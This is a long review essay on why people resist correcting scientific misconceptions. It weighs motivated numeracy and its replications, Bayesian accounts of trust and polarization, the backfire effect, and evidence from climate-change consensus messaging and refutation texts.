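*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) was among the first papers to report a failure to replicate the effect. It found that people in general read politicized data in a biased way, but did not find that more numerate people were more biased. A guest post on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), discussed whether the study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters, a co-author of the original paper, objected more generally that small samples of whoever is available do not represent typical Americans, and so cannot show that the effect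 is absent.

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, changed the topic to immigration and tested 746 people in Western Europe. They reported that they had reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, but also that highly numerate people were no more polarized than others. Kahan had predicted that highly numerate people would be more polarized, so later reviewers count this study as a failure to replicate.

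Persson, Andersson and colleagues made a larger attempt in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Preregistered means that the researchers published their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result. Yu and Opfer report that the study had 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of ideology. Others have called its results mixed.

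Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed the study in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* to meet the objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as Kahan, from AmeriSpeak, a survey panel that represents the US population. They had first checked with one of the original authors that the panel would be representative enough, and they preregistered the analysis. Each person read a table about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. The four numbers in the table were the same as in the original experiment.

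People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result fitted their politics. More numerate people also did better, but numeracy helped almost exactly as much when the result went against their politics (an estimated effect of 0.110) as when it fitted them (0.111). If the original pattern had held, numeracy would have had an effect close to zero when the result went against their politics.

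On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the bias was smaller among more numerate people, the opposite of Kahan's pattern. People with below-average numeracy were 19 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer fit their views, compared with 2 points for people with above-average numeracy. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it does not show that numeracy removes the bias. Only about 470 people saw the gun table, fewer than in the original experiment, and the study's strongest evidence is the combined result for all five issues. On taxation, the pattern resembled Kahan's but was also not statistically significant.

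Stagnaro and colleagues also listed ten earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce the effect. One attempt, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results.

In their own study in 2024, Yu and Opfer also found no reliable sign that numeracy increased the effect of political outlook. They gave the original tables to 1,000 adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. When they analysed the two gun versions separately, numeracy changed the effect of politics in only one, and in the opposite direction to what Kahan predicted.

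They then ran an unplanned analysis. Before showing anyone a table, they had asked each person whether gun control, or a new skin cream, was likely to make things better or worse. When they used these opinions instead of political outlook, numeracy did help people more with data that matched their opinion than with data that did not. This was just as true of the skin cream as of gun control, and few people would lose friends over their opinion of a skin cream. The result therefore gives little support to Kahan, and suggests that skilled people rely on what they already believe, whether or not a group is involved. Because the analysis was unplanned, it needs to be repeated before anyone builds on it.

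Together, these studies make it unlikely that skill with numbers generally makes people read political data in a more biased way. The original estimate was uncertain, and the best-designed replication found no effect across five issues. In surveys, educated Americans are still further apart on climate change and evolution than less educated ones, but an experiment that once seemed to explain why no longer does.

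### The bias towards congenial results

The simpler finding, that people read data more accurately when they like the answer, has replicated better. It appears in Kahan's experiment, in Ballarini and Sloman's, and in the large study by Stagnaro and colleagues. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Lind and others on the effects of taking in refugees. In that study, 69 per cent of people answered correctly when the result fitted their beliefs, compared with 51 per cent when it did not.

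The size of this effect varies a great deal. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2024) reports two studies in the United Kingdom, with 556 and 1,198 participants. Each participant judged two invented pieces of research on stricter rules to cut carbon dioxide emissions. One showed that the rules reduced emissions and the other that they increased them, with equally strong evidence. Participants rated what each table of results showed on a six-point scale. An unbiased reader's two ratings would mirror each other, so any imbalance showed which way a reader leaned.

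People who favoured stricter rules tended to conclude that the rules worked, but the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.11, so attitudes accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in bias. Numeracy did not reliably strengthen or weaken this tendency, though it did make people better at noticing that the two tables pointed in opposite directions. Participants' position on the left or right did not predict the bias, perhaps because climate policy divides British parties less sharply than American ones. Hutmacher and colleagues mention that an earlier study of mask mandates with the same design found a correlation of 0.34.

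Some studies found no bias in how people read data, even on questions that divide the parties in public. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans. In Yu and Opfer's study, people read 50 per cent of the gun tables correctly when the data agreed with their earlier opinion and 52 per cent when it did not.

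Where the bias does appear, neither liberals nor conservatives seem especially prone to it. A 2022 study by Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston concluded that there was "little evidence" of a difference between the two groups, as quoted in a report by Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues that re-examines the study.

How hard the evidence is to interpret may matter more than people's politics. Gustafsson and colleagues showed people in the United Kingdom a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism. They measured participants' ideology with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers conservatism, traditionalism and attitudes to authority. At first, participants were more accurate when the correct answer fitted their ideology. They then saw the same table again with help. In one experiment, a text explained how to do the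 calculation, and the bias shrank only slightly. In the other, the table included the percentages, and the bias shrank substantially.

Participants in both experiments had a second look, but only the percentages made a large difference. Some of the improvement could still have come from having another look, because the help always came the second time. Gustafsson and colleagues describe earlier work by Dieckmann and others with a similar result. People read a forecast that a law allowing concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights tended to think the higher numbers were more likely, while people less keen on guns tended to think the lower ones were. This difference shrank greatly when people saw a graph showing that the middle of the range was the most likely.

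Other attempts to simplify the evidence have helped less. Baker and others made the contrast between the numbers in a table more obvious, but the bias fell only slightly, perhaps because people still had to realise that they needed proportions. Yu and Opfer drew the proportions as coloured lines, which raised accuracy from 43 to 56 per cent, but the lines helped no more with data about guns than with data about skin cream.

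These results fit Kunda's limit better than they fit the strongest version of Kahan's argument. If people cared only about protecting their standing, they would find a way to reject the percentages too. Instead, they seem to favour their own side when the evidence leaves room for it, and to accept the correct reading when it is plain. But a fictional table is an easy case, because people can accept what it shows without believing that gun bans work. The church pupil could likewise read a table about fossils correctly and keep her existing beliefs.

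Kahan's account of the plumber could still be right without motivated numeracy, because the harm of disagreeing with one's neighbours does not depend on one's skill at arithmetic. But the prediction about skill distinguished his theory from its rivals. We would also expect a modest bias, equal at every level of skill, if people simply trust data less when it contradicts what they think they have good reason to believe. Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by controlling for participants' prior beliefs about the policy in the table. The advantage of a politically congenial answer fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, which suggests that politics has some effect of its own, though a short questionnaire may not fully measure people's beliefs.

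The experiments also varied only the data and left out the most important part of the theory, which is what people stand to lose among their friends. Participants answered questions online about invented data, and nobody they knew was going to hear their answers, so S in the plumber example was close to zero. Kahan could reply that people carry their habits of self-protection into private settings, and they may well do so. But a proper test of his theory would have to vary what people stand to lose.

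## The view that resistance follows from whom people trust

According to the trust explanation, a person who resists a refutation may be weighing it sensibly, given her earlier beliefs and which sources she considers reliable. This can happen even when she has nothing to lose by accepting the refutation.

The pupil from the church learned almost everything she knows about human origins from other people. She has never dated a fossil or compared two genomes, so to believe a refutation text, she has to accept that others have done this work competently and reported the results honestly. Epistemic trust is the willingness to take a source's word as evidence, based on how competent and honest the source seems.

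*Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people do not give this trust blindly. Because humans depend so heavily on communication, they risk being misinformed by accident or on purpose, and the paper claims that they have cognitive mechanisms for guarding against both. It considers honesty a bigger problem than competence. A speaker's interests often overlap with the listener's but rarely match them exactly, so the speaker sometimes gains by misleading. A listener who wonders what a scientist stands to gain is using an ordinary and useful ability, but she has much less to go on than when she judges a neighbour she has dealt with for years.

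In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), the philosopher Neil Levy applies a similar idea to people who reject expert consensus. According to Alex Worsnip's review of the book, his main examples are beliefs about climate change, evolution and vaccines. Levy emphasises higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good other evidence is or who is likely to be right. A fossil is direct evidence about human ancestry. The fact that most biologists have reached a particular conclusion is higher-order evidence, and so is the fact that every adult the pupil respects believes the opposite.

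According to a summary by the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, Levy thinks belief formation looks largely rational once we notice how much higher-order evidence people use. New Books Network's introduction to an interview with him describes the same thesis in terms of deference to peers and authorities. People go wrong when their surroundings are "epistemically polluted", for instance when a lobby group passes itself off as a research institute. Levy would therefore improve the signals people use to decide whom to believe, which he thinks respects their autonomy because it gives them better evidence.

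This defends people for holding the belief without showing that the belief is true. It also doesn't explain why a congregation that rejects evolution usually trusts scientists about antibiotics. Deference to one's community explains the difference only if the community thinks scientists are less reliable about evolution, whether it has a reason to think so or some other cause leads it to.

### One statement and two listeners

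Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the role of trust precise. Let H be the hypothesis that human activity is causing most of the recent warming, and let E be a climate scientist saying so confidently on the radio. Then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how likely the scientist is to make the statement if it is true with how likely he is to make it if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the listener's belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

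Nora and Tom both start out 40 per cent sure that H is true. Nora thinks scientists report what they find, while Tom thinks they say what suits their politics. Tom would therefore expect scientists to say H is true almost as often if it were false as if it were true.

| Listener | Chance of the statement if true | Chance of the statement if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief before | Belief after |
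|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 90% | 10% | 9 | 40% | 86% |
| Tom | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 40% | 41% |
| Tom, if he takes confidence as a sign of weak evidence | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% | 31% |

Nora ends up fairly convinced, while Tom's belief hardly changes. The calculation doesn't depend on what either of them wants to be true. Having more scientists repeat the statement would do little to convince Tom, since he thinks they all share the same politics.

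In the last row, Tom is even more suspicious. He thinks scientists with good evidence would speak cautiously and argue about details, and that they sound certain mainly when the evidence is poor. To him, the statement is therefore evidence against H, and it lowers his confidence in H while raising Nora's.

Trust is separate from prior belief, which is what a person believed about the question before seeing the new evidence. Someone who trusted scientists as much as Nora but started out only 5 per cent confident that people are warming the climate would end at 32 per cent. The statement would have raised her confidence a lot, but she would still doubt the claim, and a survey would count her with Tom.

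### When the same evidence drives people apart

Psychologists long treated opposite movement of this kind as a clear sign of irrationality. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when such movement is irrational. If two people agree about how the evidence depends on the hypothesis, and differ only in how likely they think the hypothesis is, Bayes' theorem requires them to move in the same direction. They can move apart if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, as Nora and Tom disagree about scientists' honesty.

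Jern and his colleagues applied this to a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other suggesting that it does not. Afterwards, both sides were more certain of their original views.

Jern's team imagined a supporter of the death penalty, Alice, who is 80 per cent sure that it deters crime but thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that most experts believe it does. Bob's figures are the reverse. Both assume that nine studies in ten get the correct answer when the experts are right, but that bias makes a study no better than a coin toss when the experts are wrong. Two studies will then conflict 18 per cent of the time if the experts are right and 50 per cent of the time if they are wrong, so a conflicting pair is evidence to both readers that the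 experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts probably disagree with her, her belief in deterrence rises from 80 to about 88 per cent. Bob reasons in the same way, and his falls from 20 to about 12 per cent.

Jern and colleagues also offer an explanation of a 1975 study by Daniel Batson, which is closer to the case of the pupil from the church. Batson asked people to read a story in which church leaders had covered up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Less religious readers became more doubtful, but strongly religious readers became more certain. Batson suggested that the believers had reacted defensively to a threat. Jern and colleagues point out that some Christians believe the world will challenge their faith because it is true. In their illustration, someone with this worldview puts the chance of frequent challenges at 60 per cent if Jesus is the son of God and 40 per cent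 if he isn't, so each challenge slightly strengthens her belief. The pupil may respond to a refutation text in the same way if her church has taught her to expect clever arguments against scripture.

These are reconstructions, and Jern and colleagues do not claim that the people in the original studies reasoned this way. To test whether people can reason this way, they ran an experiment with 417 people recruited online. Participants saw how common four invented diseases were among patients with certain symptoms. Two diseases belonged to one class and two to another. Participants said which class a patient's disease probably belonged to, saw two contradictory test results, and judged again.

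For some participants, one test pointed to the most common disease, which was in the class they favoured, and the other pointed to the rarest, which was in the other class. A sensible reader would dismiss the test that pointed to the rarest disease and become more certain. When the researchers reminded participants that the tests couldn't both be right and asked which was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent became more certain, compared with 22 per cent in a control condition where the tests named only the two classes. Other participants saw results that should have made them less certain. With the same reminder, 63 per cent became less certain, compared with 39 per cent of the controls.

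Many people did not respond as the theory predicted. Without the reminder, the most common response among those predicted to become more certain was to become less certain. Jern's team claimed only "qualified support" for the theory. But the disease was invented, so nobody had a political or religious stake in it. People can therefore become more entrenched after mixed evidence even when they have nothing to protect.

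In 2016 the psychologists John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky took the same approach to climate change. They told representative samples of Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus on human-caused warming, and fitted a statistical model linking support for free markets, trust in climate scientists, belief that scientists agree, and belief in human-caused warming. Among Australians, supporters of free markets moved towards the scientists' view more than opponents did. Among Americans, the strongest supporters of free markets moved away from it. In the model, the cause was active distrust of climate scientists among a small number of conservatives, who resemble Tom in the last row of the table.

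The American result has not held up well. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker failed to reproduce it in a larger American sample, and *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports no backfire among people with low trust in climate scientists. So few people seem to treat what scientists say as evidence of the opposite. Tom's milder distrust, which leaves his view close to where it started, is more plausible.

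People may also distrust different things than Tom does. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, researchers showed people the results of a survey of climate scientists. Sixty-five per cent doubted that it accurately represented all knowledgeable scientists. Only about a fifth of these doubters, or 13 per cent of everyone who saw the survey, thought the scientists had misstated their views. Most of the doubters (85 per cent) suspected that the scientists surveyed were not typical. This suspicion can weaken a statement as much as suspicion of lying, because a biased selection of scientists could produce the same statement even if it were false. But a communicator would have to answer it differently, by explaining how the scientists were chosen.

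### Why a partisan difference does not reveal a motive

If people with different beliefs and different trust can diverge without a political motive, much of the evidence for politically motivated reasoning becomes ambiguous. Researchers usually look for such reasoning either by describing the same study to everyone but switching its result, as Kahan did with the table about gun bans, or by keeping a message the same and switching the party that endorses it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that both designs often fail to isolate the motive.

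The switch changes several things at once. When a supporter of gun control reads that a ban increased crime, she both dislikes the result and thinks it unlikely, and she may check the numbers twice for either reason. Similarly, a label from the opposing party may make a message both unwelcome and seemingly less reliable. Random assignment makes the people in each condition alike on average, but it cannot separate two changes that always occur together.

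The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised the same difficulty about climate change in a 2019 review. A conservative who dismisses a climate study may have what Kunda called a directional goal, or he may have an accuracy goal and doubt the study's source. Druckman and McGrath argued that, on the existing evidence, the two explanations were equally plausible. The difference matters because someone with an accuracy goal should listen to a source he finds credible.

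Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring prior beliefs. When Stagnaro's team did this, most of the political difference remained, as the previous section described. But they asked about the policy in the table, and distrust of researchers who study it could still differ by party.

Other researchers have varied how much people can think. They measured what participants believed about the climate, then had some of them judge arguments about global warming under time pressure or while doing another mental task. Participants who could think more judged the arguments more consistently with their earlier beliefs. But once the researchers took these beliefs into account, extra thought did not increase the effect of party, as it should have if people use reasoning to defend their party. People who were only trying to be accurate could have produced this result.

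A cleaner experiment would change what people want to be true without giving them evidence about it. Researchers could invent a food additive, promise half the participants a bonus if it turns out to be safe, and give everyone the same laboratory report. The bonus carries no information about safety, so people who want only to be accurate should reach the same estimate with or without it. If those promised a bonus judge the additive safer than the others do, they have a directional goal.

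Standing in a church or party differs from money, so its effect needs its own test. Researchers could first measure each participant's beliefs and trust, then tell a randomly chosen subset that other members of their group will see their answers. Afterwards, a private bet that pays for correct answers would help show whether participants had changed their minds or only their public answers.

### Whether trust is itself motivated

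Kahan can accept that people disbelieve scientists they distrust, and reply that people decide whom to distrust based on which side they think the scientist is on. In that case, distrust is one way people protect their group membership, not a separate explanation for why they resist correction.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested this on climate change, nuclear waste and the carrying of concealed handguns. They described invented scientists with impressive credentials, including professorships at leading universities, to a large, representative sample of American adults. They varied only the position each scientist took. For example, some participants read that a scientist considered climate change an established danger, and others read that he considered the evidence too uncertain. Participants then said whether he was a trustworthy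 and knowledgeable expert.

Hierarchical individualists, who tend to doubt environmental dangers, were much more likely to call the climate scientist an expert when he doubted the danger too. Egalitarian communitarians did the reverse. The two groups also disagreed, along the same lines, about what most expert scientists think. If people mainly regard those who agree with them as experts, each group can sincerely believe the experts agree with it. Kahan and Braman concluded that teaching people what scientists believe, or trying to increase general trust in scientists, would not be enough to end such disputes.

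A Bayesian can answer that the position a speaker takes is evidence about his competence. A professor who recommends a herbal cure for cancer loses credibility whatever his credentials, and few people would call that bias. According to Jern and colleagues, researchers generally accept that it can be rational to judge evidence partly by whether it fits what one already knows.

Suppose two readers both think there is an 80 per cent chance that the professor is reliable. A reliable professor is right nine times in ten, and an unreliable one is right half the time. One reader is 90 per cent sure that people are warming the climate, and the other is 10 per cent sure. When the professor says that they are, the first reader's confidence in his reliability rises to 87 per cent and the second reader's falls to 59 per cent. If he had said the opposite, the two figures would be swapped. Two people who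 want only the truth would therefore show the pattern Kahan found.

In the same calculation, however, the second reader's belief in human-caused warming still rises from 10 to 34 per cent, even though he thinks less of the professor after hearing him. Someone who starts with the same figures and thinks less of the professor, but doesn't change his belief about warming at all, is not following Bayes' theorem. We can't tell these two readers apart by asking them only whether a scientist is an expert.

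Lord and his colleagues thought people in their death penalty experiment went wrong when they used their criticism of unwelcome studies to become surer of the belief that had made them critical. They did not object to the criticism itself. Jern's team reply that becoming surer can also be legitimate. When two medical tests contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a doctor who discounts the less likely result has some reason to be more confident in her diagnosis.

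Bayes' theorem nevertheless limits what distrust can justify. A person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold after hearing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. In the last row of the table, a confident statement lowers Tom's belief from 40 to 31 per cent. To be consistent, he must let the absence of such a statement raise it to 73 per cent. If scientists began to sound hesitant, he would have to count this as strong evidence that people are warming the climate. A doubter is therefore inconsistent, however much he distrusts scientists, if he becomes more doubtful both when they agree, which he takes as a sign of collusion, and when they disagree, which he takes as a sign that the evidence is weak.

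*Rational Polarization* makes the general point that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, people cannot rationally predict which way their opinions will shift, whatever their background beliefs and whomever they trust. The pupil from the church would break this rule if she knew before opening the textbook that it would leave her surer of her church's teaching. The paper also argues that predictable polarization can be rational, but only if the standard assumptions are given up.

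The Bayesian account may also explain too much. Bayes' theorem shows how Tom should update his belief given a likelihood ratio, but it doesn't determine the ratio. A theorist who can choose Tom's level of trust after seeing how he responds can therefore make almost any response look rational. Cook and Lewandowsky's model has this weakness, since they fitted it to the responses it was meant to explain. In their model, support for free markets also affects trust in climate scientists. Tom might have good reasons for connecting the two, such as a belief that scientists favour regulation, or he might distrust the scientists because their findings would justify regulations he dislikes.

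In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler tested for motivated trust by asking people for estimates on politically sensitive subjects, including climate change, immigration and gun laws. Each person gave a figure that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A source that was either truthful or false then told them that the correct answer was higher or lower than their figure. Because they had considered both equally likely, neither message gave them any reason to think better or worse of the source. Even so, people were more inclined to believe the source when its message suited their politics.

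This is better evidence of a directional goal than a partisan difference in how people read a table, because the design removes the usual effect of prior beliefs. It shows that politics can affect trust, but not that politics accounts for most of the distrust outside the laboratory. Thaler's participants knew nothing about the source they were judging, whereas the pupil has known her pastor for years and probably needs no political or religious motive to trust him more than a textbook author.

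## The view that explanation and attention are what is missing, tested on climate change

If people reject a scientific conclusion mainly because they lack a good explanation or have not thought about it, a clear explanation should shift their views, whichever group they belong to. Climate change is a good test because researchers have tried many ways of correcting misconceptions about it.

A study's result depends heavily on what it measures. A correction can teach someone a specific fact, such as how many climate scientists think people are warming the planet. It can also change her general belief about whether people are warming it, or her attitudes and policy preferences, such as whether she supports a carbon tax. Any of these can change without the others.

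### How global warming works

In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark (2016) argue against what they call stasis theory, the idea that culture overwhelms anything people might learn from climate science. They name Kahan as a proponent and argue that his surveys tested the wrong kind of knowledge, because they asked about science in general. If almost nobody knows how global warming works, a survey can't show what effect that knowledge would have.

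The mechanism of global warming is fairly simple. Sunlight reaches the ground mostly as visible light. The ground warms up and gives off the energy as infrared light, which greenhouse gases absorb, so the energy takes longer to escape into space. When people add more of these gases, the energy escapes even more slowly and the Earth gets warmer.

Ranney and Clark asked 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego to explain how global warming happens. Twelve per cent mentioned gases trapping heat, 3 per cent named the greenhouse effect, and nobody correctly described how the gases absorb light. Three-quarters wrongly said that damage to the ozone layer was a major cause. But 80 per cent accepted that the world was warming, so most of them must have come to believe it without understanding the mechanism, perhaps by trusting scientists or the people around them. Those who knew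 more about the mechanism were somewhat more likely to accept warming (a correlation of 0.22), but the survey can't show whether the knowledge or the acceptance came first.

The researchers then taught people the mechanism. In three experiments, participants read a 400-word explanation, which takes about two minutes. In a fourth, high-school chemistry students had 45 minutes of lessons over a week. The table shows each group's change as a share of the change that was possible. Acceptance among the Berkeley students, for example, rose from 6.20 to 6.54 on a nine-point scale, which is 12 per cent of the possible increase.

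| Participants | Knowledge gain | Acceptance gain | Knowledge gain at delayed test | Acceptance gain at delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 students in California and Texas | 41% | 14% | not tested | not tested |
| 80 Berkeley students | 52% | 12% | 48% (4 days) | 9% |
| 38 adults online | 41% | 11% | 28% (5.5 days) | 11% |
| 63 high-school students | 26% | 15% | 14% (34 days) | 6% |

People learned a good deal about the mechanism of global warming, but their general belief in it changed much less, partly because most of them already accepted it.

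Ranney and Clark found no sign that conservatives resisted. Among the adults online, conservatism was almost unrelated to the gain in acceptance (a correlation of −0.03). Of the eight most conservative participants, five became more accepting and one became slightly less so. But with only 38 people, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.35 and 0.29, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between left and right. The statistical evidence for some of the gains is also weak. The gain that the Berkeley students kept after four days is barely significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a rise.

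Two further experiments used statistics instead of a mechanism. In one, 38 adults guessed seven figures about the climate and then saw the true values, and their average acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8. In the other, 104 Berkeley undergraduates saw true but misleading figures of the kind campaigners use, such as the Earth's slight cooling between 1940 and 1975. Acceptance fell from 6.5 to 6.2 among students who saw two such figures, and was 5.9 among those who saw eight, who also rated their own knowledge much lower.

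Berkeley students lean left, so these figures moved them away from the position their politics favour. That is hard to explain if people process evidence mainly to stay in line with their group. It also means people who know little about a subject are easy to mislead, even when they hold the correct belief.

Ranney and Clark think that knowing the mechanism of global warming should protect people from misleading figures better than knowing other facts does. Two people can cite opposing statistics or experts without settling the argument, but someone who says that extra greenhouse gases do no harm has to say which step of the mechanism fails. In Kunda's terms, knowing the mechanism leaves people fewer believable justifications for the conclusion they would like to reach. Ranney and Clark did not test this directly, since nobody in these experiments learned the mechanism and then saw the misleading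 figures.

Supporters of this view also point out that acceptance of climate change has grown over the decades, even though politicians still disagree about it. In the Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment* (2025), a record 77 per cent of Americans said there was solid evidence of rising temperatures. The trend shows that opinion can change, but hotter summers could account for it just as well as better explanations could.

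### Failing to stop and think

In a related account, the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand propose that people often know enough to spot a false claim but don't stop to consider it. In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), they showed about 3,400 Americans true and false political headlines and gave them a test of reflective thinking. A typical question on such tests is how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the correct answer is five cents.

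People who did better on the test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the false ones suited their own party. Kahan's theory predicts instead that reflective people will use their ability to defend falsehoods that suit their side.

Pennycook, Rand and several colleagues took this further in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021). Participants who judged whether headlines were accurate distinguished true from false fairly well. But when others said which headlines they would share, whether a headline suited their party mattered more than whether it was true. Asking people to rate the accuracy of a single headline before they decided what to share made them somewhat more selective. The researchers concluded that most people don't want to spread falsehoods, but that social media draws their attention away from accuracy.

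The headlines in these studies were mostly new to the people who read them, and the second study measured what people would share, not what they believed. The pupil from the church, by contrast, has heard about human origins all her life. Asking her to think about accuracy would give her an accuracy goal, but if she has never learned how natural selection works, more thought may just lead her back to what her pastor said.

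### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

For some years, a well-known finding suggested that explanation could do more harm than good. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students a news story implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 American invasion. Some versions included a correction describing an official report that had found no such stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who didn't. Even then the effect was inconsistent, and a second study with simpler wording did not reproduce it among conservatives as a whole.

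Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). In five experiments, more than 10,000 people read corrections on 52 issues, many of them sharply partisan. None of the corrections backfired. Both liberals and conservatives generally moved towards the facts, even when these reflected badly on their own side.

In a 2021 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Nyhan accepted that backfire effects are rare and argued that they can't explain why false beliefs last. He thought a better explanation was that the effects of corrections fade while politicians and the media keep repeating the false claims.

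His 2019 study with Porter, Reifler and Wood had also helped show how little correcting a fact can change. After supporters of Donald Trump read corrections of false claims he had made, they believed the claims less but thought as well of him as before.

The absence of backfire, where a correction makes people more convinced of their misconception, rules out only the most extreme version of the group explanation. A weaker version could still be right if Kahan's plumber changes his mind less than he should, or if he accepts a fact he loses nothing by accepting but keeps his general belief that scientists exaggerate.

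### What a consensus message changes

Messages about scientific agreement show this gap between a fact and a belief more clearly than any other correction. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) ran the largest trial, with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Participants read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and some also read that most scientists consider it a crisis.

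The message about human causes improved people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised belief in climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the question. Worry rose by 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero, and support for public action did not rise. Adding to the message that scientists see a crisis made no difference.

The message worked better on people with right-leaning views and on those with less trust in climate scientists, because they had underestimated the agreement more. This fits the knowledge explanation well, since the people who knew least about the agreement learned the most, even though they also had the most reason to resist.

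*The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* reported a similar pattern in 2016. In that study, information about the consensus changed people's beliefs about the climate in the short run, but not their views on whether policy action was warranted or how much of their own money they would donate to climate causes.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), information about the scientific consensus again changed people's perceptions of that consensus more than their other attitudes, but it lowered trust in climate scientists among strong supporters of free markets. Chinn and Hart write in *Effects of consensus messages and political ideology on climate change attitudes* (2021) that the evidence on whether such messages persuade people is inconsistent.

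Longer and more varied material has similar limits. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (2025) reports a trial in which 935 climate sceptics each read either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or an article on another topic. The climate articles strengthened the belief that climate change is urgent by 0.23 standard deviations. But an equally weighted index of beliefs, policy support, personal action and a donation rose by only 0.07. The change in belief alone would raise a simple average of the four by about 0.06, so the other three can hardly have changed.

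### Refutation texts about the climate

Refutation texts might do better, because they address the misconception itself. Few trials on climate change have measured politics or emotion as well as learning. *What does climate change look like to you?* (Jacobson, 2022), a doctoral dissertation, did both with 371 adults online. The text explained the difference between weather and climate, which many people confuse when they take a cold winter as evidence against warming. Some readers also saw pictures of either polar scenes or weather, which represented climate change accurately or inaccurately.

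Readers generally understood climate change better afterwards and had a more favourable attitude towards accepting it. Those who saw pictures understood it better than those who did not, especially the long time span over which scientists measure climate. Support for climate policies and taxes rose only among readers who saw an inaccurate picture of weather. A picture of an alarming storm may make people want action even if it misleads them about what climate is. The finding comes from one condition of one study, but it shows that support for a policy can rise for reasons unrelated to understanding.

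*Roles of Grain Size and Emotions in Conceptual Change*, the 2026 conference abstract, compared an ordinary expository text on climate science with versions that added an analogy, a refutation or both. All three expanded versions deepened readers' explanations, and readers gained similar amounts of knowledge at first. Only the version with both additions made readers feel more positive. So making the lesson more pleasant did not teach people more, which matches the result of the vaccine stories. The abstract does not report whether readers' acceptance of climate change shifted.

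### How quickly the gains disappear

Nearly all of these studies tested people straight after the correction. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, followed people for longer. They contacted Americans four times in autumn 2020, and 2,898 took part in the last round. In the first round, participants read real articles on climate science. In the next two, they saw either more science, an opinion piece by a sceptic, a story about the parties' disagreement over the climate, or something unrelated. In the last round, they only gave their views.

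The science articles at first made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused warming. The articles also briefly raised support for government action. But the gains soon faded, and sceptical opinion pieces eliminated them. Stories about the parties' disagreement had no measurable effect. According to GW Today's *Study: Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt the scientific consensus after reading sceptical content.

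*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017) reports an experiment with 2,167 people in which a message about the scientific consensus raised estimates of agreement among scientists by about 20 percentage points. When people also read a claim that scientists disagree, the entire gain disappeared. That claim alone lowered estimates by 9 points. Warning people in advance that some groups spread misinformation for political reasons helped preserve the effect of the true message.

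Ordinary forgetting, rather than loyalty to a group's belief, could explain much of the decline after the lesson. The trainee teachers in the opening section also relapsed, and their misconceptions were not tied to any church or party.

A group can also sustain a false belief just by repeating it, even if nobody would punish a member who dissented. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people who accepted climate science found sceptical claims more believable when they met them a second time. The increase was about as large as it was for claims that agreed with the science. If repetition has this effect on people who have no wish to believe a claim, it probably also affects someone who hears the claim every week from people he likes.

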